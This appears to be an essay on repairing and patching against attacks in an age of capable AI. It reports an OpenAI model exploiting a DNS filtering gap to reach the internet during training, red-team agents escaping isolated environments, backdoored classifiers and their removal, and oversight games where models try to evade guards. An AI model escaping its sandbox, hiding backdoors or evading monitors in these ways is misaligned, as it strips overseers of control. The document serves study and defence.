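To stop an attack by shutting down a function, a defender needs to know only that the attack depends on that function. OpenAI did this on a large scale in September 2026. On 20 September, one of its internal models was training on a search task in which it was supposed to identify a person mentioned in a blog using a stored copy of the web. But it found a gap in the filtering of DNS requests, which computers use to look up internet addresses, and used the gap to question an outside chatbot.

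A monitoring system flagged the unauthorized internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026). The run still continued for about two and a half hours because an automatic stop failed and staff were unsure whether the run should have ended.

OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. Inference means running a trained model, and tools let the model act, for example by executing code. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), before ending the pause OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the DNS gap and attack its own system to look for others. The company already understood the DNS gap, but the pause also protected it against gaps that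 nobody had found.

The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days by OpenAI's count. In the meantime, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, with source code and hints to help them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet, and sent messages between tasks that should have been isolated. OpenAI patched the faults, barred models in training from the live internet, and added two independent blocks, either of which would have stopped the September access.

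In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI reported that its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. Harder routes may remain, and the company accepts that future models may find other gaps. Condon (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company had also told reporters it expected to "hit pause" again.

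Pauses like this delay research. After the Hugging Face intrusion in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then checked each kind of work separately before letting it restart. OpenAI says meeting its new standards has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research."

A narrow shutdown can also move the risk elsewhere. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, their share of its AI processors fell by about 59 percent in a week, but the allocation to other models rose by about 17 percent, which made up most of the difference, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Pausing one model achieves little if the others can exploit the same fault.

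The off switch also has to work. OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room, which must authorize each research job before a model produces output for it. Within 35 seconds of a stop order, the job can get no more model output, even if its other code keeps running. The 35-second figure is OpenAI's own, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company has published no independent test results.

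### A short approved list

A defender can list the few things a system needs to do and forbid everything else, instead of switching the system off. The defender then has to know the system's legitimate work but not the attacker's methods. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early worked this way. It listed the circumstances in which passing was safe, so nobody had to correct the network's judgement of other circumstances. Apple's 2023 iPhone update instead blocked only the addresses the attackers had used.

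Suppose a training job could contact a million internet addresses but needs only 12. A defender who tries to block the dangerous ones must judge all million, while one who approves only those 12 can ignore the rest. But an attacker can still use the 12, and each may have faults.

OpenAI's agents escaped in July through a server on their approved list, the Artifactory server that supplied their software packages. GitLab (2026), which makes tools for software developers, argues that the escape revealed a risk people overlook when they draw up such lists. They usually consider what data could leave through each entry. But a package server is also a program that authenticates callers and has vulnerabilities of its own, so approving it gives an attacker a chance to exploit them.

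The list also has to cover everything the system needs, which may be hard to work out. For its offline training, OpenAI built a large, indexed collection of stored web pages. One of its security engineers, posting anonymously in September, had explained that taking the models offline was difficult because training draws on many resources and tools, and thousands of researchers build and modify the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thought that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the safety benefit would justify this for a company acting alone.

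OpenAI's solution avoids that drawback because it does not physically disconnect the infrastructure, which keeps the connections it needs to operate. The barrier between the models and the internet is therefore still largely software that might have faults.

### Removing a whole class of faults

Defenders can remove a whole class of faults without finding each one, but they must know that the class exists. A memory-safe language, for example, rules out overflows everywhere in a program. Consumer Reports' *Apple's New iPhone Memory Protections Safeguard Devices Against Sophisticated Attacks* names two such languages: Apple's Swift, introduced in 2014, and Rust, which Android has used since 2021.

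Defenders who repair what they do not understand have to change code that mostly works. Even a partial measure can require changes to nearly all of it. In iOS 15, Apple began separating the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system, by the type of data it holds, which makes it harder for an attacker to pass one type off as another. The kernel's programmers had to adopt the new method throughout, and by the next version they had converted an estimated 95 percent of the code, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Macs get Apple’s new memory protection?* (2025).

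Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes a protection that Apple added to its chips with the iPhone 17 in September 2025. When a program asks for a small piece of memory, the system marks that piece with a secret tag, and the chip allows access only to requests that carry the same tag. Neighbouring pieces have different tags, so an overlong name that spills into the next piece causes a mismatch, and the operating system can stop the program. The system also changes the tag when it reuses memory, so an attacker cannot reach the new contents through an old reference.

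Strictly speaking, this is a mitigation, because the faulty code is still there, but it also applies to faults nobody has found. Apple's own attack team tried to rebuild exploits that spyware makers had used against iPhones so that they would work on the new system. The team could not get any of them working, even after substituting new memory faults for the ones that no longer worked.

The protection took about five years to develop, takes up chip area and memory, and slows the processor. It does not stop an overflow that stays inside a single piece of memory, although Apple considers such faults extremely rare. It also depends on keeping the tags secret. Spectre attacks could have revealed them, so to remove one class of faults, Apple had to understand another well enough to design defences against it.

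In May 2026, less than a year after this protection went on sale, the security company Calif announced what it called the first public exploit to get past it and corrupt kernel memory on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. The exploit combined two vulnerabilities and gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. In a passage quoted in *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit*, the exploit's makers credit Claude Mythos Preview with helping to find the vulnerabilities and develop the exploit. An attacker would first need to run a program on the Mac, and Apple had promised only to make exploits much more expensive.

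Formal verification can exclude more than memory faults. A typical proof establishes a statement of this form:

If the hardware behaves according to model H, then for every input x, the program satisfies specification S.

"Every input" includes inputs no tester would have thought of, so the defender does not have to anticipate the exploit. But somebody has to write S, which requires knowing exactly what the program should and should not do. Somebody also has to construct the proof and revise it when the program changes.

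The guarantee fails if the real processor departs from H. Many hardware models describe the result of each instruction but not how long it takes. Even if a program has a valid proof that its output never contains a password, a Spectre attack could recover the password from timing. The proof may also assume that the compiler translates the program correctly, and trusting the proof requires trusting the software that checked it. Formal verification can remove the need to understand individual exploits, but an attacker who knows more than the defenders about the hardware, or about what they forgot to specify, can find exploits that the proof does not rule out.

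### Rebuilding a component

Defenders can also replace a whole component, which should remove any hidden fault in it. Reinstalling a computer's software removes malicious software that nobody has located, provided the installation copy is clean. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic is gradually replacing outside software components with its own. The new components will have faults too, but an attacker with exploits for the old ones will have to find new exploits.

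Sometimes a repair removes a vulnerability that nobody knew was there. The developers of Brotli, a common data compression tool, fixed a programming error in February 2026. In its tests during the September pause, OpenAI found that attackers could have used the error to run their own code on other people's systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had still not released a new version by then, months after the fix. The error looked like an ordinary bug, so they had no reason to hurry. They could fix it without understanding the danger, but understanding it might have led them to release the fix sooner.

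Replacing a trained model is harder. The bank that suspects a backdoor in its loan classifier could train a new classifier, but it hired an outside company because it lacked the expertise to train one itself. Blocking the inputs that trigger the backdoor does not help much if the attacker can keep making new ones. Kaneko concludes that an effective defence has to recover the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. For some models, though, defenders do not need to recover this rule.

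### Getting an answer without showing the trigger

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to remove backdoors from machine learning models, even backdoors that no efficient test can detect. The paper compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none. The method builds on random self-reduction, a technique from the 1980s that replaces one question with several random questions whose answers together give the answer to the original.

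Suppose the correct answer for any whole number x from 0 to 100 is 7x, with arithmetic wrapping around at 101, so that 101 counts as 0 and 102 as 1. A supplier provides a model f, but has tampered with it so that it is wrong for five of the 101 possible inputs. One of the five is 20, for which the correct answer is 140 − 101 = 39, but f outputs 0.

The defender wants the answer for 20 and has no idea that it is a trigger. She picks a random number r, say 57, and asks the model about x + r = 77 and r = 57. Then she subtracts:

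f(77) − f(57) = 34 − 96 = −62, which wraps around to 39

She gets the right answer without entering 20. The method works because the correct rule is linear, so the answer for x + r minus the answer for r always equals the answer for x. She needs to know that the rule is linear, but not that the multiplier is 7.

The supplier can choose x but not r. Because r is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, x + r is too, whatever x is. Each query therefore has a 5 in 101 chance of returning a wrong answer, and the subtraction has at most a 10 in 101 chance of being wrong. The defender can repeat the procedure with fresh random numbers and take the most common result. After 15 repetitions, the chance that most of them are wrong is less than one in 30,000.

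Two assumptions matter most here:

- The model must be right on most random inputs. Each attempt uses two answers, so the majority is reliable if the model errs on fewer than a quarter of them. The defender can estimate the error rate from a random sample of cases with known answers.
- The correct rule must be linear, or close to it. This is an assumption about the world, not about the model, so the supplier cannot change it. But if it is false, the method can give wrong answers even when the model is honest.

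The model must also answer each query separately. If it could remember the query 77 when it received 57, it could subtract one from the other to recover the trigger. A fixed mathematical function cannot do this, but an AI agent with memory might.

Simple subtraction fails for quantities with limits, such as an applicant's income. Adding a random amount may produce a value outside the range in which the model is accurate, and an attacker can choose x to make this likely. Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random points on a straight line with x, so that each point on its own is a typical input. They extrapolate linearly from the model's answers at those points to estimate the answer at x, repeat this several times, and take the median.

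Small errors grow with the number of input quantities. With n quantities, the basic method guarantees an answer within a margin δ of the correct one only if the model is usually accurate to within δ/(20n). For 50 quantities, the model's usual error must therefore be at least a thousand times smaller than the margin. The attacker can still choose where in the margin the answer falls, though an improved version uses trusted data to remove any consistent bias.

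Another of their methods builds a complete clean model for some yes-or-no classifiers, including shallow decision trees. It uses the suspect model only to learn which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates from trusted data how much each one counts. A dishonest supplier could hide an important combination only by making the model less accurate than the method allows, and the defender can check the model's accuracy beforehand.

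In general, these methods guarantee that the answer is almost the same as it would have been without the backdoor, but that answer may still be wrong. Random queries must be drawn from the whole set of normal inputs. Small random changes to x, a common defence against other attacks on models, would not be enough because the supplier could tamper with every input near x.

The methods work only if the correct rule has a simple, known structure. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the correct answers had no pattern, the defender would do no better than by learning from scratch. They describe their results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques could one day protect real models, but it is hard to see what x + r would be for a language model if x were a request to review code.

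### When there is nothing to replace

All these repairs require defenders to know roughly where the fault is. Iran's engineers replaced the broken centrifuges at Natanz, but if Stuxnet caused the breakdowns, the fault remained in the computers that controlled them. Defenders who don't understand an attack also have trouble checking their repair. If the attacks stop, the repair may have worked, or the attacker may be waiting.

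The affected function may also be indispensable. Under a policy that OpenAI published in November 2026, its models train without live internet access. After training, employees can give them wider access to the internet, staff messages on Slack, and the company's code and infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledges that this increases the risk and plans to rely more on the models' training and on real-time monitoring. Isolating the models completely would prevent employees from using them for much of their work.

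An attack through people or institutions leaves even fewer options. Suppose an AI system has persuaded the members of a government committee to trust it, and nobody can work out how. The government could restore the committee's computers from a clean copy, but it couldn't restore the members' judgement that way. It could suspend the committee, limit it to routine decisions or choose new members by lot. But whatever persuaded the old members might also persuade the new ones, because they would have the same kind of mind.

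## Whether the fix arrives in time

A correct fix protects only the systems that have received it. The attacker can keep using the same exploit on the rest, so a defender who gets every step of the loop right can still lose by being slow.

### Adding up the delays

The exposure window is the time from the first use of an exploit until the fix is in place wherever it is needed. If defenders take the steps one after another, it is a sum:

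exposure window = time to notice + time to explain + time to repair + time to deploy

Suppose defenders take 10 days to notice an attack, 3 to explain it, 7 to write a patch and 40 to install it on every machine. The window of exposure is then 60 days. An AI assistant that explained the attack and wrote the patch ten times faster would cut those two steps from 10 days to 1, leaving a window of 51 days. Halving the installation time instead would shorten the window to 40 days.

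In practice, the steps can overlap. Microsoft revoked Flame's certificates long before anyone reconstructed the attack, and a quick mitigation like that can end most of the exposure early. A faulty patch prolongs the exposure because it adds another round of repair and deployment.

Late detection can also make it harder to learn how an intruder got in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly report of Google's incident response business Mandiant, describes 2025 investigations in which intruders had been inside for a median of 14 days before anyone noticed, and 122 days in espionage cases. Some intruders who used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed for nearly 400 days, while the standard practice is to keep logs for 90. By the time such a victim notices, it has usually deleted the records of the initial entry.

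Shortening the window does nothing about the damage from the first attack:

total loss = first loss + (daily loss × exposure window)

If an attack costs a company $100,000 immediately and $10,000 a day until the flaw is fixed, a fix that takes 60 days brings the loss to $700,000, and a fix that takes one day brings it to $110,000. A company with $1 million in reserve survives either loss but has good reason to work faster. If the immediate loss is $2 million, the company fails however quickly it fixes the flaw.

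If an attacker strikes every target on the first day, no defender can learn from an earlier victim in time. Human criminals can seldom do this because they are short of staff, and extortionists need victims who are able to pay. A superhuman AI might have neither constraint. Even when the attackers are human criminals, the first victims' losses are growing. Kutscher describes how ransomware groups, which lock up a victim's data and demand payment, deliberately destroy the backups and other systems the victim would need to recover.

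### More reports than repairs

If a researcher finds a fault before any attacker does, defenders may be able to repair it before the exposure window opens. AI models made such early discoveries common in 2026. Much of the data on them comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April to find vulnerabilities in widely used software and report them to its maintainers.

The security company Tuskira analysed roughly the first nine weeks. According to Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*, it counted 1,596 verified vulnerabilities, about 6 percent of which had a visible patch. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the company's own figure of 97 patches as of 22 May. Over 63 days, this gives:

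- Reported: 1,596 / 63 ≈ 25 a day
- Patched: 97 / 63 ≈ 1.5 a day
- Backlog: 1,596 − 97 = 1,499, growing by almost 24 a day

At that pace, maintainers would need more than two and a half years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived. They acknowledged the median report within about five hours, so they were not ignoring them.

Tuskira is a vendor promoting its own method for deciding what to patch first, so it benefits if the gap looks large. Its analysts also treat the 6 percent as a lower bound, because some maintainers fix faults without announcing it. Newer figures from Anthropic (2026) are better evidence because they cover a longer period, although they still miss some unannounced fixes.

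| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates maintainers patched about 3.2 vulnerabilities a day, twice the earlier pace. But new reports arrived at about 21 a day, and the backlog tripled. Anthropic removed duplicates from its November totals, so these rates are approximate (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

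Maintainers had also had little time to work on the newest reports, but that explains only part of the backlog. Even if all 629 patches had gone to vulnerabilities reported by 22 May, about 60 percent of those vulnerabilities would have had no known patch more than five months later.

The patch count might be low because maintainers are overwhelmed or because many of the findings are not worth fixing. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about the early data and objected that Anthropic would not release details. VulnCheck (2026), a company that sells vulnerability data, counted 202 fixes after five months, less than 1 percent of the 26,153 findings Anthropic had claimed by then. That percentage is a poor measure of how fast maintainers work, because most of those findings had never reached a maintainer.

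The sceptics have some grounds for doubt, because Anthropic's count of valid findings includes real bugs that maintainers decline to fix, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check. Findings can also wait for review before they reach maintainers. By November, outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966 candidate findings, and Anthropic says this human review is the rate-limiting step.

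A member of the OpenSSL project, which maintains a free software library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, writes in Infosecurity Magazine that the project received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. A little over 400 vulnerability reports in twelve months led to 43 published vulnerabilities. An engineer still had to read and answer the other nine in ten, and it is often harder to rule out an exploit than to confirm one. AI-written patches might speed up the repairs, but someone would still have to decide which reports need a patch.

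### Rushing the last step

Most maintainers get their vulnerability reports from sources other than Glasswing, which accounts for a very small part of the total. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published vulnerabilities for the year by 13 November. Another tracker had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Only 442 of the 2026 vulnerabilities came from Anthropic. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching by many different researchers and companies. Some of the increase comes from databases adding old records, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

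Every organisation that runs the affected software then has to install the patches, and a patch can break things that worked before. According to Tuskira's analysts, a fix to a memory fault can change a program's timing, a stricter input check can reject data that other programs rely on, and upgrading one component can force upgrades to several more. Companies therefore usually test a patch for two to six weeks, or longer for specialised equipment. Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between the private report of a vulnerability and an installed fix.

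An organisation can shorten its exposure window by installing a patch without testing it, but this raises the risk that the patch will cause an outage. In an emergency, it may deliberately take systems offline. On 21 October, organisations around the world rushed to fix serious flaws that AI had helped researchers find in PHP, a language used to build websites. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* reports that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, urged them to install the fixes or take vulnerable systems offline until they could. The emergency affected banks, airlines and government services, as well as Wikipedia and parts of the BBC.

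In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency. Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, blamed the rush to patch software vulnerabilities. Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities* quotes Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, as saying she suspected the same cause.

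The causes known so far are more varied:

- **NSA:** Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had stopped some systems from restarting properly, according to HeadTopics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott*. The agency itself mentioned only scheduled maintenance.
- **Microsoft:** A network change exposed a defect in a fix that the company had been deploying since the summer. Microsoft did not immediately disclose what the fix was for, and denied that AI had caused the outage.
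- **FAA:** The agency stopped installing a set of routers that had led to a nationwide halt in departures.
- **JPMorgan Chase and Apple:** The bank blamed a software bug and Apple an internal update.

Only the NSA's outage has an official explanation that involves urgent security patches. The other outages are weak evidence that the large number of vulnerabilities is already breaking systems, but they show how much damage a faulty change can do.

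### How many faults are urgent

A vulnerability that no attacker ever uses has no exposure window, so the backlog overstates the danger. In the middle of the year, FIRST, an international association of security response teams, found that many vulnerabilities were being published, but the small number that attackers were exploiting, or soon would, had stayed roughly flat. It expected people who maintain code to have about twice as much work, but those who patch live systems to have a steady load.

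Other data from the first half of 2026 supported the same conclusion. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), an analysis of VulnCheck's records, found that attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, roughly as many as in earlier periods. Attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI, or 1.3 percent, which is about the rate for vulnerabilities in general. The US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities also showed no rise by July, according to *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (Business Standard, 2026).

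This was less reassuring by November. FIRST had forecast 66,000 vulnerabilities for the whole year, and the count had passed 97,000 with six weeks to go. Attackers still exploited about 1.4 percent of them, but the total had doubled, so there were twice as many urgent repairs. VulnCheck had added 1,363 exploited vulnerabilities to its catalogue during the year, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). The figure for all of 2025 was 884, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). Garrity had counted 495 by the end of June, so the monthly pace appears to have risen from about 80 to about 190. Part of that increase could come from VulnCheck looking harder or learning late of older attacks.

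Even 1,363 is a small part of 100,000, and a single organisation has to deal with far fewer. Tuskira gives the example of a company that runs 1,200 copies of nginx, a common web server program, when a critical flaw is found in it. Only three copies need emergency action after the company sets aside those that lack the vulnerable feature, do not use it or cannot be reached from outside.

This kind of sorting works because defenders know roughly what human attackers look for. A superhuman attacker might combine several faults that defenders had ranked as minor and planned to patch last.

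Finding many bugs also need not create a backlog. Mozilla, which thinks humans can still understand the bugs AI finds, shipped its 271 Firefox fixes in one release. A July update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433 bugs, of which Google's own staff had reported 401. Both companies write the code, employ the engineers who fix it and can send updates directly to users.

For most other products, a fix takes more steps to reach users. A single flaw in ImageMagick, a free image-processing tool, can reappear in 18 or more packages that other groups maintain. Some products no longer get fixes at all. Many supermarkets run their refrigeration through a controller called the XWEB EVO, whose manufacturer stopped issuing patches for it in March. VulnCheck has since published 14 vulnerabilities in the device, and attackers are exploiting two of them. Owners can keep the controller off the open internet,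 but they can get rid of the vulnerabilities only by replacing it.

### What a patch tells the attacker

Publishing a patch helps attackers as well as defenders. When the programmer with the name field releases her corrected version, anyone can compare it with the old one and see that she has added a limit on length. An attacker who had never heard of the fault can then try a long name on every machine that still runs the old version. Attackers can do the same with commercial software by comparing the program files from before and after an update.

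Researchers try to limit this by withholding the details. Anthropic follows a convention of publishing them 90 days after discovery or, if a patch appears sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to update. But in open-source projects, the corrected code is usually public as soon as a maintainer saves it.

A fix is sometimes public before users can install it. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, describes popular projects whose maintainers fixed a vulnerability in their working copy of the code but never added the fix to the version people download. Many of the changes cite the number of a security advisory. He says his automated searches have found thousands of these gaps, though he has held back the full results. Similarly, Brotli's developers fixed a dangerous error months before they released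 the fix.

Estimates of how quickly attackers move differ enormously:

- Garrity finds that, among vulnerabilities attackers are known to have used, the median time from publication to first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.
- Google's average was 63 days in 2018, −1 in 2024 and −7 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative number means that exploitation began before a patch existed.
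- An adviser at the security company Recorded Future told Business Standard that the average had fallen from 72 hours to 24 in a year, but the article does not explain how the company measured it.

The first two figures differ in large part because Garrity takes the median time from publication to first exploitation, whereas Google takes the mean time from the patch. A few zero-days exploited long before their patches can make the mean much lower. For example, if attackers first used five vulnerabilities 100 days before the patch, 10 days before it, and 5, 20 and 50 days after it, the mean would be −7 days and the median 5 days.

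Both series show attackers getting faster, and the quickest now respond within hours. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable machines to attract attackers, and one of them recorded an attempted attack on the refrigeration controllers 1 hour and 40 minutes after the vulnerabilities appeared in the US national database.

Defenders have been getting slower at patching. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations in 2025 and found that they took a median of 43 days to patch a vulnerability fully, up from 32 the year before, CyberScoop reports. They had fully fixed only 26 percent of the vulnerabilities that the US government lists as exploited, down from 38 percent.

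Fixes can still come too late even though the median repair takes 43 days and the median exploit arrives on day 80, because half of repairs take longer and half of exploits arrive sooner. About 23 percent of the exploited vulnerabilities in Garrity's data were attacked on or before the day they were published, so faster patching after publication could not have prevented the first attacks. CISA now advises organisations to patch the most dangerous vulnerabilities within as little as three days.

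A superhuman attacker would learn less from patches, because it could find faults itself. It might use them to work out which of its exploits the defenders had discovered, and switch to the others. Withholding details would then give defenders little protection, and they would depend more on patching quickly.

### Ten months to patch DNA screening

In one case from biology, defenders were slow but, as far as anyone knows, it did not matter. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has requested something dangerous, such as the gene for a toxin. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), from a team led from Microsoft, showed that AI tools could redesign hazardous proteins so that the software no longer recognised them reliably.

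The team ran a small first test before a workshop in October 2023. Nearly all of the redesigned sequences passed screening at four companies, according to The Tech (2025). At the workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised the researchers not to distribute their paper.

The researchers kept the problem quiet while they worked with the makers of the screening software on a patch. This work took ten months, and the patch then went to DNA companies around the world, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that about 3 percent of the potentially dangerous sequences still got through after the patch. The figures from before and after the patch come from different sets of sequences, so they don't measure the improvement exactly, but it was clearly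 large. *Science* published the study in October 2025, two years after the workshop.

An open-source maintainer could rarely keep a fault secret for that long. Deployment was simple for the biologists because the patch had to reach only the companies that screen orders, not millions of users. They also faced hardly any attackers. In WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA manufacturer, says his company has referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years. He thinks the number of people attempting misuse "may be very close to zero."

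The ten-month delay was therefore tolerable mainly because no attacker had probably found the weakness yet. If an attacker had found it first, the first harm might have been an outbreak, which better screening of later orders could not have contained. A capable AI with hostile aims would also change Diggans's estimate, since one such AI could place more dangerous orders than everyone who has tried so far.

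The patch may not last either. In a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) found that the patched software held up against widely used design tools, but they expect it to become less effective as those tools improve. They want software that judges what a sequence would do instead of how closely it resembles a known hazard, but none is ready for use. If that software also takes many months to build and distribute, its developers will have to finish it before anyone demonstrates an attack that gets past the current patch.

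## What trusted weaker models can supply

Defenders who are short of time or staff can use AI. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 to help sort through its intruders' actions. The most capable model available may be a poor choice, because it could be the attacker or act to protect it. A trusted weaker model is less capable than the model it helps to check, and its users judge it unlikely to work against them. It probably could not find the attacker's exploits itself, but it might still be useful if checking an explanation or a repair takes less ability than finding the exploit did.

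This is true of some claims and false of others. A claim that a program can be exploited says that at least one input works:

there is some input x for which the attack succeeds

Anyone who has x can run it and watch. A claim that a patch is complete says something about every input:

for every input x, the attack fails

One failed attack doesn't establish this. Checking is therefore easy in the first three of these cases and hard in the last:

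- **A reproducible crash.** The checker enters the 24-character name and sees the program fail.
- **A failing test.** The checker runs it before and after the patch. It should fail the first time and pass the second.
- **A formal proof.** A simple program can check every step, even if finding the proof took a genius.
- **A claim that no other route exists.** The checker has to search for one, and a weak checker may miss what a strong attacker would find.

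Testers can rarely try every possible input. They could try every name length from 1 to 10,000 almost instantly, but if the fault depended on the lengths of four such fields together, there would be 10¹⁶ combinations, and a computer testing a million a second would need about 317 years. A formal proof can cover all of these combinations at once, within the limits of its specification.

### Judging a stronger model's account

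Sometimes the weaker model has nothing to run and must decide whether to believe what a stronger one tells it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) measured how well language models do this in four games where a "Houdini" tries to evade oversight and a "Guard" tries to stop it.

They rated the players on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, then

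chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50 percent chance of winning. A Guard 400 points behind wins with probability 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 percent, and one 800 points behind wins about 1 percent of the time.

Each model also had a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's comparisons of models' answers. A gap in general ability does not always produce an equal gap in skill at a particular game. Two competent tic-tac-toe players always draw, for example, even if one is much more intelligent. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each role, and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ratings.

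| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, identify the hidden killer through discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games partly because a judge who guessed would be right half the time, while a player acting at random in the other games would almost never win.

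The estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step, and every step has to succeed. In a game that favours neither side at equal ability, a single 400-point step succeeds 9 percent of the time. A 200-point step succeeds 24 percent of the time, so two in a row succeed only about 6 percent of the time. A chain helps only if the game favours the Guard. If the Guard had a 400-point advantage at equal ability, a single 400-point step would succeed 50 percent of the time, and two 200-point steps would both succeed 58 percent of the time.

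Backdoor Code is the closest of the four to checking software for an exploit. The Houdini adds a backdoor to a short program. To win, it has to keep the program passing its original tests, supply an input that makes the program give a wrong answer, and avoid the Guard's suspicion. More capable Houdinis did better, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no better at fooling the Guard than those from less capable models.

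That is encouraging for weaker checkers, and in the actual matches even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half the time against the weakest Guards. The 10 percent estimate is much lower because it comes from the fitted lines, which are assumed never to level off. But Engels and colleagues say that their backdoors were often obvious to people and that a real one might be spread across several files. They also told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to be, so the experiment is weak evidence about a model with long practice at hiding faults.

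### Making strong models argue

A weak judge might do better with a second strong model that has an incentive to find fault with the first. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two models to argue about a question in short statements. A person then judges which model gave more true, useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so training should push each model to expose the other's errors.

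*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. The critic argues that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The model that wrote the change traces the function step by step. The critic then objects to one step, a library call, and the model cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version. The judge now only has to look up a version number, which a trusted weaker model could also do.

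The original theory assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, which human debaters lack. In 2020, *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, described what went wrong when people debated physics problems in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false, but could only reply that each step had a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct, so the judge has trouble telling flawed arguments from correct ones. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

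They give an example using RSA-2048, a very large number. A test proves that it has prime factors, but nobody knows what they are. A dishonest debater who wants to deny that it has any picks a suitable number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one of these must be false, but to reliably say which, an opponent would have to be able to find the factors, which no one can do. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would fool a judge, because the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for factors. The dishonest arguments about physics were harder to tell from honest ones.

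Checking a few steps of a long argument at random doesn't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong, a judge who checks 20 has a 2 percent chance of finding it. The other 98 percent of the time, the judge sees 20 correct steps, just as in an honest argument. A stronger model's assurance that a patch is complete could easily have the same weakness, because a single open attack route would make it false.

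Prover-estimator debate shifts the job of finding the error to the prover. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator only gives each one a probability. The prover then has to pick a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If the prover cannot find one, the estimator wins. Suppose the estimator gives each step of a 1,000-step argument a 99.9 percent chance of being right. If the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37 percent chance of being right. A dishonest prover who hid the error so well that even she cannot find it has no good way to show which probability is wrong.

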